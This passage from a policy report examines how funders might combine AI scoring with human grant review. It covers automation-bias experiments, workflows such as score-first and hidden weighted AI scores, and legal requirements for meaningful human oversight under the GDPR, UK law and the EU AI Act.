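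The jar task is closer to scoring an application, because people could move part of the way towards the advice. Bo and colleagues measured this movement with the same ratio as w, the weight on the AI score. The disclaimer lowered w, but none of the three methods made people significantly better at telling good numbers from bad ones. Highlighting made people less likely to adopt a good number in full.

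On the logic questions, people also gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the AI's advice than after making the right choice. A funder therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when the AI has misled them.

Villavicencio and colleagues found a different problem with highlighting. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a score for each step of the reasoning, and some the uncertain words highlighted. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

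Highlighting words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step didn't change agreement, but participants who saw them checked less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% among participants who saw no uncertainty information. None of the displays made people's answers more accurate.

The researchers suggest that the scores for each step were clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, people used one machine output to check another, which is still automation bias. A reviewer who sees "field data: none, 5% uncertainty" may feel that someone has already checked for field data.

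It is hard to say why highlighting reduced over-reliance in one experiment and raised agreement in the other. Bo and colleagues had people answer before seeing the advice, while Villavicencio and colleagues showed the model's answer from the start. Their tasks and displays also differed. A funder would have to test its display on its own reviewers.

Showing reviewers fewer cues may work better than marking everything. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict incomes and reoffending with advice from a statistical model. GPT-4 wrote a comment on how each fact about the person might support that advice. Showing every comment, all at once or in turn, did not significantly improve decisions. Li and colleagues then trained an algorithm to choose which comments to show, based on how earlier participants had reacted to them. With this selection, people saw fewer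 comments, over-relied on the advice less and made more accurate decisions. But the algorithm had to learn from cases with known answers, which funders mostly lack.

### More time for doubtful cases

If anchoring happens because people adjust too little from the number they see, more time might help them adjust further. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2020) tested this with 47 people who predicted whether students would pass a class. Participants practised first and were told that the AI was 85% accurate. Of the AI's 36 predictions, the researchers reversed 8 that had been correct. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per student and 67% when they had 25 seconds.

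The second experiment, with 479 people, used the AI's real mistakes. Some participants got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. The extra time alone made little difference when the AI was unsure and wrong. In those cases, these participants were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for people who had 17.5 seconds for every case. Another group, who had the same time limits but also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high, were right 43.8% of the time.

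People who worked without the AI were right on 61.8% of these cases. Extra time and a confidence label therefore recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy people lost by seeing the AI's wrong answer. Overall accuracy was about 61 or 62% in every group, including the one without AI.

More time may have worked better in the first experiment because the reversed predictions were easier to spot. The AI had originally got those cases right, so the evidence usually contradicted the answer shown. In the second experiment, the evidence was often misleading. The design also can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the extra time, because no group saw the label without the extra time.

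Unexplained extra time may even have made people distrust good advice. Participants who got more time on low-confidence cases without knowing why agreed with the AI's confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% for those who got equal time on every case. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that spending so long on the AI's weakest cases made it look worse than it was. A funder that gives reviewers extra time for some applications should probably tell them why.

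### When flags make reviewers miss more

Suppose a model gives wrong scores to 20 of 200 applications, and reviewers notice every wrong score they check. If they check half of the applications, they will miss 10 of the 20 wrong scores. The funder then introduces flags, and reviewers start checking 90% of the flagged applications and 20% of the others.

If the flags mark 12 of the 20 wrong scores, reviewers miss 1.2 of those and 6.4 of the other 8, or 7.6 in total. If the flags mark only 8, reviewers miss 0.8 of those and 9.6 of the other 12, or 10.4 in total. In the second case, reviewers do slightly worse than they would without flags, even though they check nearly every flagged score.

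Flags reduce the number of missed errors only if

share of errors flagged > (c − u) ÷ (f − u)

where c is the share of applications that reviewers checked before, f is the share of flagged applications they check now, and u is the share of unflagged ones. Here that is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 43%, so the flags must mark at least 9 of the 20 errors.

The flags also save work. If the funder flags 30 applications, reviewers make 61 checks instead of 100. If they made 61 checks at random, they would miss about 14 errors, so even the weaker flags catch more errors than no flags for the same effort. They do harm only because reviewers respond by checking less. The funder could avoid this by requiring reviewers to keep checking some unflagged applications, though that would save less work.

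Reviewers check unflagged applications less because they treat a missing flag as reassurance. This is partly justified, since 10% of the AI scores were wrong before the flags, and with the weaker flags about 7% of the unflagged scores are wrong (12 of 170). But reviewers in the example cut their checks on unflagged applications from 50% to 20%, much more than the small drop in risk would justify. They also can't tell whether an application has no flag because the model read it correctly or because it made the same mistake on every run.

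MIT Solve's tool is an extreme case. Staff looked at all the applications it marked "to review" but, apart from an audit, none of the others, so every confident mistake outside the audit went uncorrected.

Errors the AI makes with high confidence can also be the hardest for people to catch when they do check. In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people working without AI were right on 61.8% of the cases the AI got wrong with low confidence, but on only 29.8% of those it got wrong with high confidence, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The students in the high-confidence cases probably looked like typical passes or failures and turned out otherwise. An unusual project that resembles past failures could mislead a model and a reviewer in the same way, and it would not be flagged as uncertain.

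Some errors that a model makes with high confidence leave other signs that the funder can detect. If the annex to the leak sensor application is a scanned image that the software could not read, the funder can flag the application because the model received no text from those pages. The reviewer would then know which pages to open.

### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Airport security has a similar problem with rare mistakes. Few bags contain a weapon, and people who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. Software therefore adds false images of guns, knives or bombs to the X-rays of real bags. It then displays a message that the image was a test, whether or not the screener reported it. Screeners see threats more often and learn at once whether they missed one, and their managers learn how many they miss.

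A funder could plant errors in AI rationales to test whether reviewers catch them. For example, it might take an old application with a year of field trials in its annex, attach a rationale that lists a lack of field data as a weakness, and see whether reviewers object. This would give reviewers some of the feedback that funding otherwise lacks. They would also see errors more often, which should help if a long run of good advice makes people stop checking.

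In their first experiment, Rastogi and colleagues planted errors of this kind by reversing some of the AI's predictions. Even when given the most time, participants accepted a third of them. The researchers planted only eight because too many obvious mistakes could have destroyed participants' trust in the AI. A funder would also have to plant few errors, or its reviewers might start rejecting good advice.

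Planted errors would take up more of a funding reviewer's time than an airport screener's. A screener looks at a bag for a few seconds, but a reviewer can spend hours on an application, so each reviewer might see only one or two tests in a competition, which is too few to judge anyone. Even a reviewer who caught 7 out of 10 planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If the whole programme caught 70 out of 100, the range would narrow to between 60% and 79%. A funder could therefore use the combined results to assess how well its process works, but couldn't use individual results to decide which reviewers to drop.

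The tests should use old applications or invented ones, because a false rationale could harm a real applicant even after the software disclosed that the rationale was planted. The funder can plant only mistakes that the application clearly contradicts, not wrong judgments of a project's promise.

A funder could test whether flags help by planting errors, half in applications with a flag and half in applications without one, and comparing how many errors reviewers catch in each group. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors in flagged applications and 20% in unflagged ones, the missing flags are making them careless.

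## Ways to organise the review so that people still decide

Flags and planted errors are meant to make reviewers more careful with the AI output they see. A funder can also control when reviewers see that output, what it contains, and whether they see it at all. These choices affect who can catch the model's mistakes and how many reviewers adopt them, though they don't make the model more accurate.

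### Scoring before seeing the AI's assessment

A reviewer can read the application and record an independent first score before seeing the AI output, and may then revise that score. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared this order with showing the AI output from the start. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's predictions beside the X-ray, and eight saw them only after making their own diagnoses.

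When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made a diagnosis before seeing it. The second group hardly used the AI, revising only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. That equals about 5% of the number that had disagreed with the AI.

Diagnosing first seemed to help when the AI was wrong and to hurt when it was right. On the findings where the researchers expected specialists to disagree least, radiologists who diagnosed first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they scored 94% and the others 96%. Across all findings, the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 90% and 91%, while the AI alone reached 94%. With so few participants, these differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

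Diagnosing first took no extra time: both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But this may be because the radiologists barely looked at the AI output after finishing their diagnosis. They called it useful for 17% of the images, against 36% in the other group, and were much less likely to feel it sped up their work. A grant reviewer who seriously reconsidered an application would probably need more time.

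Recording an answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

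When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. The forcing groups chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the others. But people who had no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

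Across all questions, the forcing groups identified the right ingredient 57% of the time and the other groups 56%. Judging by these averages, forcing made people about five points less accurate when the AI was right. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute.

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to like and trust least the designs that protected them best. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest, a rise that could be chance.

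### Whether reviewers cling to their first score

Reviewers who write down a score before seeing the AI's could anchor on their own score instead. The radiologists made few revisions and Neotec's reviewers left four in five scores unchanged, so both groups seem to have been reluctant to move from their first judgements. CDTI argues that funders need to make it acceptable for reviewers to change their minds.

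In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which tested AI advice in pathology, experts moved much further, about halfway from their own assessment to the AI's (the average weight on the advice was 0.51). They moved whether the advice would improve their assessment or make it worse, and it influenced them more under time pressure. A hurried reviewer who scores first may therefore still follow a bad AI score.

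*First Impressions* (2026) tested AI summaries of user reviews and found that the summaries influenced people most when people saw them first. People who had already read the user reviews often did not revise their opinion after seeing the summary. They had formed that opinion from other people's reviews, so their position was closer to that of a panel member who has read colleagues' reviews than to that of a reviewer with the full application.

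The panel may benefit if reviewers stick somewhat to their own scores, since the best weight for five reviewers to give an AI as accurate as each of them can be only 1/6. It is a bigger problem if a reviewer ignores a fact she could check. A funder could ask her to confirm or reject each factual claim in the AI's rationale without asking her to reconsider her score.

The funder also has to lock the reviewer's first score before it reveals the AI output. Otherwise, a reviewer in a hurry can enter any number to see the output, then replace that number with the AI's score.

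### Comments without a score

A funder can give reviewers AI comments without an AI score. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this, at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one review labelled as AI-written, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer. They cost less than a dollar per paper, and the system wrote them all within a day.

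The conference received 5,834 responses to a voluntary survey of authors, reviewers and senior committee members. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Nearly half of the reviewers and committee members said the AI had found problems that a person would have struggled to find, and about as many said it had missed points that a person would probably have found.

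Of the reviewers and committee members, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper and 55.6% said it had not. This is weak evidence that the AI reviews didn't affect people's judgment, because people often don't notice an anchor's influence. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews changed which papers the conference accepted or improved the selection.

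Biswas and colleagues also planted errors in papers from the previous year's conference to see what the system would catch. It caught 76% of the errors in technical correctness but only 45% of those about a paper's significance. In written feedback, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. Grant panels spend much of their time on these two questions, so a funder might limit the AI to checking facts. Almeida (2026), in *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, similarly argues that AI can clearly help with formal eligibility, such as deadlines, location and missing forms.

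The AI's text can reveal its opinion even without a score. A reviewer can guess from a page of weaknesses that the model would give a low score, and Neotec's reviewers moved further when the AI's text contained value judgments. A neutral summary can also mislead reviewers by leaving out evidence. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes a system in Portugal that summarises companies' applications for help with expanding abroad. If such a summary left out the leak sensor's annex, a reviewer who relied on the summary would have no reason to look for the field trials.

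In 2020, the European Commission stopped asking individual reviewers of Marie Skłodowska-Curie training networks to score proposals, though the reviewers still agreed on scores together afterwards. *Are numerical scores important for grant assessment?* (2024) compared comments on 1,554 proposals from 2019 with those on 1,503 from 2020 and found almost no difference in length or tone. Reviewers can apparently write much the same kind of comments without scoring. But the software used to analyse the comments only counted types of words, so it could have missed a change in what reviewers praised or criticised.

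### The AI as critic

An AI critic would take a reviewer's score and comments and produce arguments against them. It might list weaknesses in an application that the reviewer scored 6 and strengths in one she scored 3. In the used-car experiment, listing arguments against a suggested price weakened its influence. The critic's arguments would be meant to weaken the influence of the reviewer's own first impression in a similar way.

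AI models can produce useful criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it with evidence. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and each paper's top-rated human reviewer scored 48.2%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues no human reviewer had mentioned.

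The comparison somewhat favours the AI because the researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviews averaged 8.8, which left more room for minor points. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewers.

If an AI critic always argues against the reviewer's score, its disagreement is no evidence that her score is wrong, because it would also have disagreed with a correct score. She should change her score only if one of the critic's points proves correct when checked.

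Reviewers may also respond more to criticism than to praise. Neotec's reviewers changed 25% of their scores when the AI suggested a lower one and 14% when it suggested a higher one, and *First Impressions* likewise found that negative summaries had more influence. A funder that used the critic only to challenge high scores would therefore lower the scores of its strongest applications.

If every reviewer uses the same AI critic, one objection could look like a consensus. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Even several different models would therefore give the panel less variety than several people would. The funder could give the critic's points to the whole panel once, labelled as coming from one source.

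### A hidden AI score with a fixed weight

A funder can keep the AI score from reviewers entirely and add it after they have finished:

final score = (1 − w) × panel's mean score + w × AI score

The funder chooses the AI score's weight, w, in advance and publishes it. With five reviewers and a weight of 1/6, the AI counts as much as each reviewer. Reviewers can't anchor on a score they haven't seen, so their errors stay as independent as they were without AI. The AI's error enters the result only once, with the weight the funder chose. If reviewers see the AI score, its influence depends on how tired they are, how persuasive the rationale is and how much they trust software.

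The drawback is that nobody can decide whether the AI is right about a particular application. Reviewer A may know that the leak sensor has a year of field trials, but she doesn't know that the model missed them, and she can't remove its score. People still decide how much AI scores count in general, but the formula can overturn the panel's ranking of an application near the funding line without anyone having considered the AI's reasons.

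A funder could restore some discretion by showing the panel the AI score once the human scores are final, and letting the panel strike out an AI score that rests on a factual error. The panel would have to apply the same standard to high and low AI scores, because panels may be quicker to look for an error when an application they like gets a low AI score.

Reviewers might also adjust their own scores to cancel out the AI's. If the AI score is three points below the mean of five reviewers and has a weight of 1/6, it lowers the final score by half a point. Each reviewer's score also has a weight of 1/6, so one reviewer would have to raise hers by three points to offset this. That is hard to do unnoticed on a seven-point scale, but several reviewers acting together could easily split the increase between them.

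To make the rule clear, the funder would have to publish both the weight given to the AI scores and how it puts them on the reviewers' scale, because the AI's influence also depends on how widely its scores are spread. Once applicants know that a model's score counts, some will tailor their applications to the model. The University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?* describes a project that set out to simulate adding AI scores to grant review and to study the effects on equality and diversity. A simulation on past applications can show which ones would have gained or lost funding, but not how applicants would respond to the rule.

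### Showing the AI output to only some reviewers

If only one reviewer in five sees the AI score and moves a point towards it, the panel's mean moves by 0.2 points. The other four scores also show the funder what people thought without AI. If the funder chooses at random who sees the AI score, it can measure the score's influence during a live competition. The same number of reviewers should see the AI score for each application, so that the funder treats applicants equally.

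Even if only some reviewers see the AI score, it can influence the others once the panel meets. At NIH, every panel member's vote counts towards the final score, but *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) reports that members anchor on the scores announced by the assigned reviewers, usually three. Suppose an AI score leads one of the three to announce a score one point lower. If nobody else reacts, the average of a 20-member panel falls by 0.05. If the other 17 members vote for the average of the three announced scores, the panel's average falls by 0.33. A funder that shows the AI score to only some reviewers should therefore collect everyone's scores before anyone announces theirs.

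### Reopening applications when the AI disagrees

The funder can also hide the AI score from everyone until the panel has finished, then reopen only the applications where the AI and the panel differ sharply. CDTI sees this kind of use as the AI's main potential value, because an extra signal could help the agency detect discrepancies and question extreme scores. Fogliato and colleagues similarly suggest that radiologists could review only the cases where they disagree with the AI, perhaps at a later stage.

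Most reopened applications should probably keep roughly the same score. If the AI is as accurate as one reviewer and all the errors are independent, the average score of five reviewers has a fifth of the AI's error variance. On average, the panel's error then accounts for one sixth of the gap between the two scores, and the AI's error for the rest. When the scores are three points apart, the panel's is likely to be off by about half a point. A funder that measured success by how many scores changed would push its panel towards the AI's mistakes.

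If staff tell the panel that the AI gave an application a 3, members can anchor on that number. Staff could instead ask for a second look without giving a reason, and mix in some applications chosen at random. But the panel would then miss useful details in the AI's rationale, such as the page where the budget counts a salary twice. A compromise is to pass on only the factual claims behind the AI score, and to reopen applications whether the AI scored them higher or lower than the panel did.

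Reopening can't help when the panel and the AI make the same mistake. If both undervalue an unusual project, their scores will be close and the application will stay closed.

### Letting applicants reply

Applicants know their own proposals better than any reviewer, so they can often spot a factual mistake immediately. In *Fair or Flawed?*, Sikimić (2025) argues that rebuttal systems and locally stored data would make AI in grant review more trustworthy. Sikimić would use AI only to supplement ordinary review, with reviewers free to override it.

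Some funders already let applicants respond to human reviews. UKRI's *Principal investigator response* invites applicants to correct factual errors and conceptual misunderstandings, and to answer reviewers' questions, but not to rewrite the proposal. The panel takes the response into account. If the funder sent the AI rationale to the leak sensor's engineer in the same way, he could reply in one sentence with the annex's page number.

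Applicants must be able to reply to an AI review before the panel decides. At AAAI-26, committee members could see the AI review when they decided which papers passed the first phase, but authors could answer it only if their paper passed. Authors rejected in that phase received the reviews along with the decision. CRANE's applicants got a new review only after the backlash that Times Higher Education reported.

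Ideally, the applicant would correct any factual errors in the AI's assessment before reviewers see it, since a reviewer who has already lowered a score may not fully restore it. This step would add days or weeks to the process and give applicants more work, especially if the AI produces long lists of minor criticisms, as AAAI-26 participants complained. An applicant can't do much about a bare score or a claim that the project lacks promise. A reply to either would be a second pitch for the project, which favours applicants who write well or use AI to write for them.

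### Which designs have evidence from funding

Neotec provides the most direct evidence from funding for having reviewers score before they see the AI output, but it had no comparison group that saw the output first. The case for that order therefore still depends partly on experiments in other fields.

| Workflow | Evidence from funding | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Score first, then see the AI output | Neotec | Experiments with X-rays, pathology and meals |
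| Comments without an AI score | European reviews without scores, but no AI | AAAI-26 survey |
| AI as critic | No direct test | Scientists' ratings of AI criticisms of papers |
| Hidden AI score with a fixed weight | Comparisons of AI and human scores on past applications | Statistical reasoning about averages |
| AI output for some reviewers only | Observations of how scores spread in NIH panels | No direct test |
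| Reopening disagreements | Proposed by CDTI after Neotec | Proposed after the X-ray experiment |
| Applicant reply | UKRI's procedure for human reviews | Author responses at AAAI-26 |

### The leak sensor under three workflows

Suppose five reviewers read the leak sensor application without AI and give it 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5 out of 7, an average of 5.6. The AI gives it 3 because it missed the annex. The only rival for the last grant averages 5.2 from its reviewers and also gets 5.2 from the AI, so the AI has no effect on the rival's score.

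| Workflow | Leak sensor's final score | Funded? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.6 | Yes |
| Score first, and one reviewer drops a point | 5.4 | Yes |
| Score first, and three reviewers drop a point | 5.0 | No |
| Hidden AI score with a weight of 1/6 | 5.17 | No |
| Hidden AI score with a weight of 1/11 | 5.36 | Yes |
| Reopened, and a panel member checks the annex | 5.6 | Yes |

In the score-first workflow, the result depends on how many reviewers trust the AI's rationale. Neotec's reviewers changed about a quarter of their scores when the AI's score was relatively far from their own. At that rate, one or two of the five reviewers here would change theirs. If three lower their scores, the sensor loses its grant, but the funder still has the five original scores. The chair could see that the average fell by 0.6 after the AI output appeared, and ask the three why they changed their minds.

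With a fixed weight, the sensor is rejected if the weight is above about 0.15. A funder that thought its model was as accurate as a reviewer would use 1/6 and reject the sensor, while a funder that thought the model's error variance was twice a reviewer's would use 1/11 and fund it. The panel would have no say in this and would not learn that the model had missed the annex.

If the funder reopens every application with a gap of at least two points, it will reopen the leak sensor application, which has a gap of 2.6. A panel member checks the claim that there are no field data, finds the data in the annex, and the score stays at 5.6.

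Suppose that the field trials were badly run, the five reviewers overlooked this, and the AI was right to give the application a 3. The fixed weight still produces 5.17, because the formula doesn't take account of the reasons for a score. A panel that reopened the application could reread the annex and lower the score much further. But if the AI had given it a 4, the gap would have been only 1.6, and the panel would have funded the sensor without reopening the application.

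## What rules require of the human decision and how to test it

Some of these workflows would break funders' existing rules. The ERC, for example, would have to change its rules to introduce an AI critic, because its reviewers may not ask an AI tool whether their review is missing important points.

### What funders let reviewers do

The ERC bases its March 2026 rules on two principles, confidentiality and non-delegation. Confidentiality means that reviewers may not send a proposal to an outside service such as ChatGPT. Non-delegation means that they must understand and judge the proposal themselves, so they may not have even a model running on their own computer summarise it to save time or write a first draft of the review for them to edit. They may use AI to polish their wording or look up background on the topic.

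American funders rely more on confidentiality. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* bars reviewers from using AI tools to analyse or critique applications, on the grounds that nobody can guarantee where the data will end up. NIH (2026) repeated the ban in May. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has a narrower rule. Its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) forbids reviewers to upload proposals to "non-approved" AI tools. NSF had approved none at the time, according to *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews* (Taylor, 2023). But if NSF approved a secure tool, the notice would not stop a reviewer from asking it for a score.

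In Britain, UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lets reviewers and panellists use AI only to refine their language, and they may not enter any part of the application into it. The Australian Research Council says its similar policy took effect in April 2026. Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council* reports that the council may discard an assessment if it suspects misuse. Cancer Research UK's *Policy on the use of generative artificial intelligence tools* forbids reviewers from using AI even to edit their critiques. Most funders bar reviewers from entering applications into AI systems, according to DORA's *Navigating AI in funding* (2026), though Germany's DFG is considering guidance on how to do it safely.

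These rules apply to reviewers and leave funders much freer. In Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026, seven organisations including UKRI say they do not use generative AI to make funding decisions but may use secure AI tools to "process" applications. The statement doesn't define processing, so a funder could classify AI scoring as processing even if a rejected applicant would consider the score a decision. This distinction can matter a great deal, as CRANE's AI rejections in a UKRI-supported network show.

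A few funders openly use AI assessments to help select projects, including "la Caixa" and MIT Solve. Stanford Impact Labs ran its 2025–26 competition as usual, then showed AI reports to its main decision-makers before they settled the shortlist. It lets applicants opt out, and people still review every proposal. The AI ranking and reports cost about $200, while the usual first round costs about $3,000, so other funders will probably be tempted to do the same.

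### When a score counts as the decision

Data protection law applies to the funder as well as the reviewer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to, and each comes with safeguards.

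Having someone sign every rejection is a less safe way for a funder to avoid Article 22 since the EU's highest court (CJEU) decided *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about consumer credit. A woman had been refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but refused to reveal how it weighted the information behind it, citing trade secrecy. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case thought this left a gap, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the loan decision and the lender couldn't explain how the score was calculated.

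The CJEU held that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision where another party "draws strongly" on the score, according to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

If a court applied the same reasoning to grants, a company that sold AI scores to a funder could be making automated decisions about applicants, even with a panel in between. But several conditions would have to hold. Article 22 protects individuals, so a company applying to Neotec could not rely on it. The score would have to use personal data, a term the CJEU interprets broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), it ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. Losing the grant would also have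 to affect the applicant significantly. A fellowship that pays someone's salary probably meets that condition, while a small travel grant probably doesn't.

It is hard to tell whether a funding panel "draws strongly" on an AI score. In a competition that funds 5% of applications, at least 95% of low scores would be followed by rejection even if nobody had looked at them. The pattern that persuaded the court in the credit case would therefore not prove that a panel relied on the score. Someone would have to show what the panel would have decided without it.

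The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that the proposal still had to go through the legislative process.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK has replaced its own version of Article 22 with new rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make significant decisions this way in most cases. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

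The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the term in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should review the decision while it can still change, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's limits and take the relevant data into account. They should do this for every decision, because spot checks leave some people with no human involvement. Organisations should also record what the person did.

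If a British funder copied MIT Solve's tool, which passes or fails the clear cases by itself and leaves only the uncertain ones to staff, the clear cases would have no meaningful human involvement under the draft guidance. Auditing 80 of them would not change that. Choosing the threshold would not change it either, because the ICO does not count designing a system as involvement in its decisions. If the decisions were significant, the funder would owe those applicants the safeguards.

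Reviewer B had the authority to give the leak sensor any score he liked, and he may have completed his training. But he never opened the annex, so he didn't take the relevant data into account. In the funder's records, he would look the same as a colleague who read everything and agreed with the AI.

Even where these rules don't apply, other laws may require public bodies to provide human review, according to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities.

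### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output (which the article calls automation bias), and disregard or reverse that output. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

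Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include research grants. The closest entries are recruitment and access to education. A model that ranks fellowship candidates might fall under one of them if the fellowship includes a job or a doctoral place, but a model that ranks applications for ordinary project grants probably would not.

The obligations haven't started yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers employment and education.

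Being aware of automation bias may not help much. Some people still followed bad advice after the training in Skitka's cockpit experiments, as did some of the physicians in Pakistan after their course.

### Whether people can do the overseeing

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm by providing false reassurance. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them: they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. But an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

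Much of the evidence from funding fits his argument. MIT Solve's screeners let most of the model's mistaken rejections stand when they saw its rationales, and the readers at "la Caixa" missed the one flagged proposal that went on to win a grant. In recruitment, too, the ICO found that employers often relied on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, a summary of the regulator's work with more than 30 employers.

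One reply is that these failures come from particular designs. MIT Solve's screeners had limited time and caught more mistakes without the rationales, while Allegheny County's call screeners could check a wrong score against their own evidence. If the design matters this much, a funder can change it and measure the result.

Green would accept part of this. He proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they show evidence that their form of oversight works and then submit the plan to public review. The remaining disagreement is whether an agency without such evidence should wait, as Green proposes, or start using the system and improve the oversight along the way, as someone who trusts in better design might prefer.

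Green's order seems safer for grants, because a funder that starts first will rarely find out about its mistakes. The consultancy Technopolis Group also found less evidence for AI in funding when its output comes close to scoring, ranking or exclusion. But Green's standard is hard to meet in full. A funder can measure how much an AI score influences its panel, but without a right answer to compare with, it can't easily measure whether the panel resists the score when it should, except by planting errors.

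### Why an override rate proves little

The simplest measure of human involvement is the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that people reject. Suppose a model recommends rejecting 100 applications and is wrong about 10 of them. One group of reviewers reads carefully and overrides those 10. Another group barely reads and overrides 10 at random, which on average lets through one good application and nine weak ones. Both groups have an override rate of 10%.

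A low override rate may mean that reviewers are deferring to the model, or that the model is usually right. A high rate can be misleading too, because reviewers may override the model often and still be influenced by it. MIT Solve's screeners passed about 35% of the applications that the model had failed, even after seeing its rationales, but screeners without any advice passed 62% of the same kind of application. The advice had therefore eliminated more than four in ten of those passes.

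"La Caixa" has published override figures for a second round. Its readers reinstated 46 of 122 flagged proposals, or 38%, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, compared with 36% in 2023. The similar rates could mean that the models wrongly flag about the same share of proposals each year, or that the readers have formed a habit of reinstating about a third of those flagged. To find out, the foundation would need to know how many of the flagged proposals the readers would have kept if no model had flagged them.

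### Withholding the score at random

To find out what reviewers would have decided without AI scores, a funder can run the model on every application, store all the scores, and show them only to a randomly chosen group of reviewers. UKRI's retrospective trial can't provide this comparison, because nobody saw the AI's conclusions when the original decisions were made. The parallel run at Stanford Impact Labs can't provide it either, because all the key decision-makers saw the AI reports, leaving no group to show how much they would have changed their minds without them.

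A funder can count changed awards by having three panels judge the same applications, one with AI scores and two without, and comparing their lists. The two panels without AI show how much panels ordinarily disagree. With only one panel of each kind, the comparison would greatly exaggerate the AI's influence, because it would include that ordinary disagreement. Suppose that a panel's average scores have a reliability of 0.6, within the range at the Norwegian funders, and that one application in five wins a grant. If scores follow a bell curve, two panels without AI would agree on only about half of the winners.

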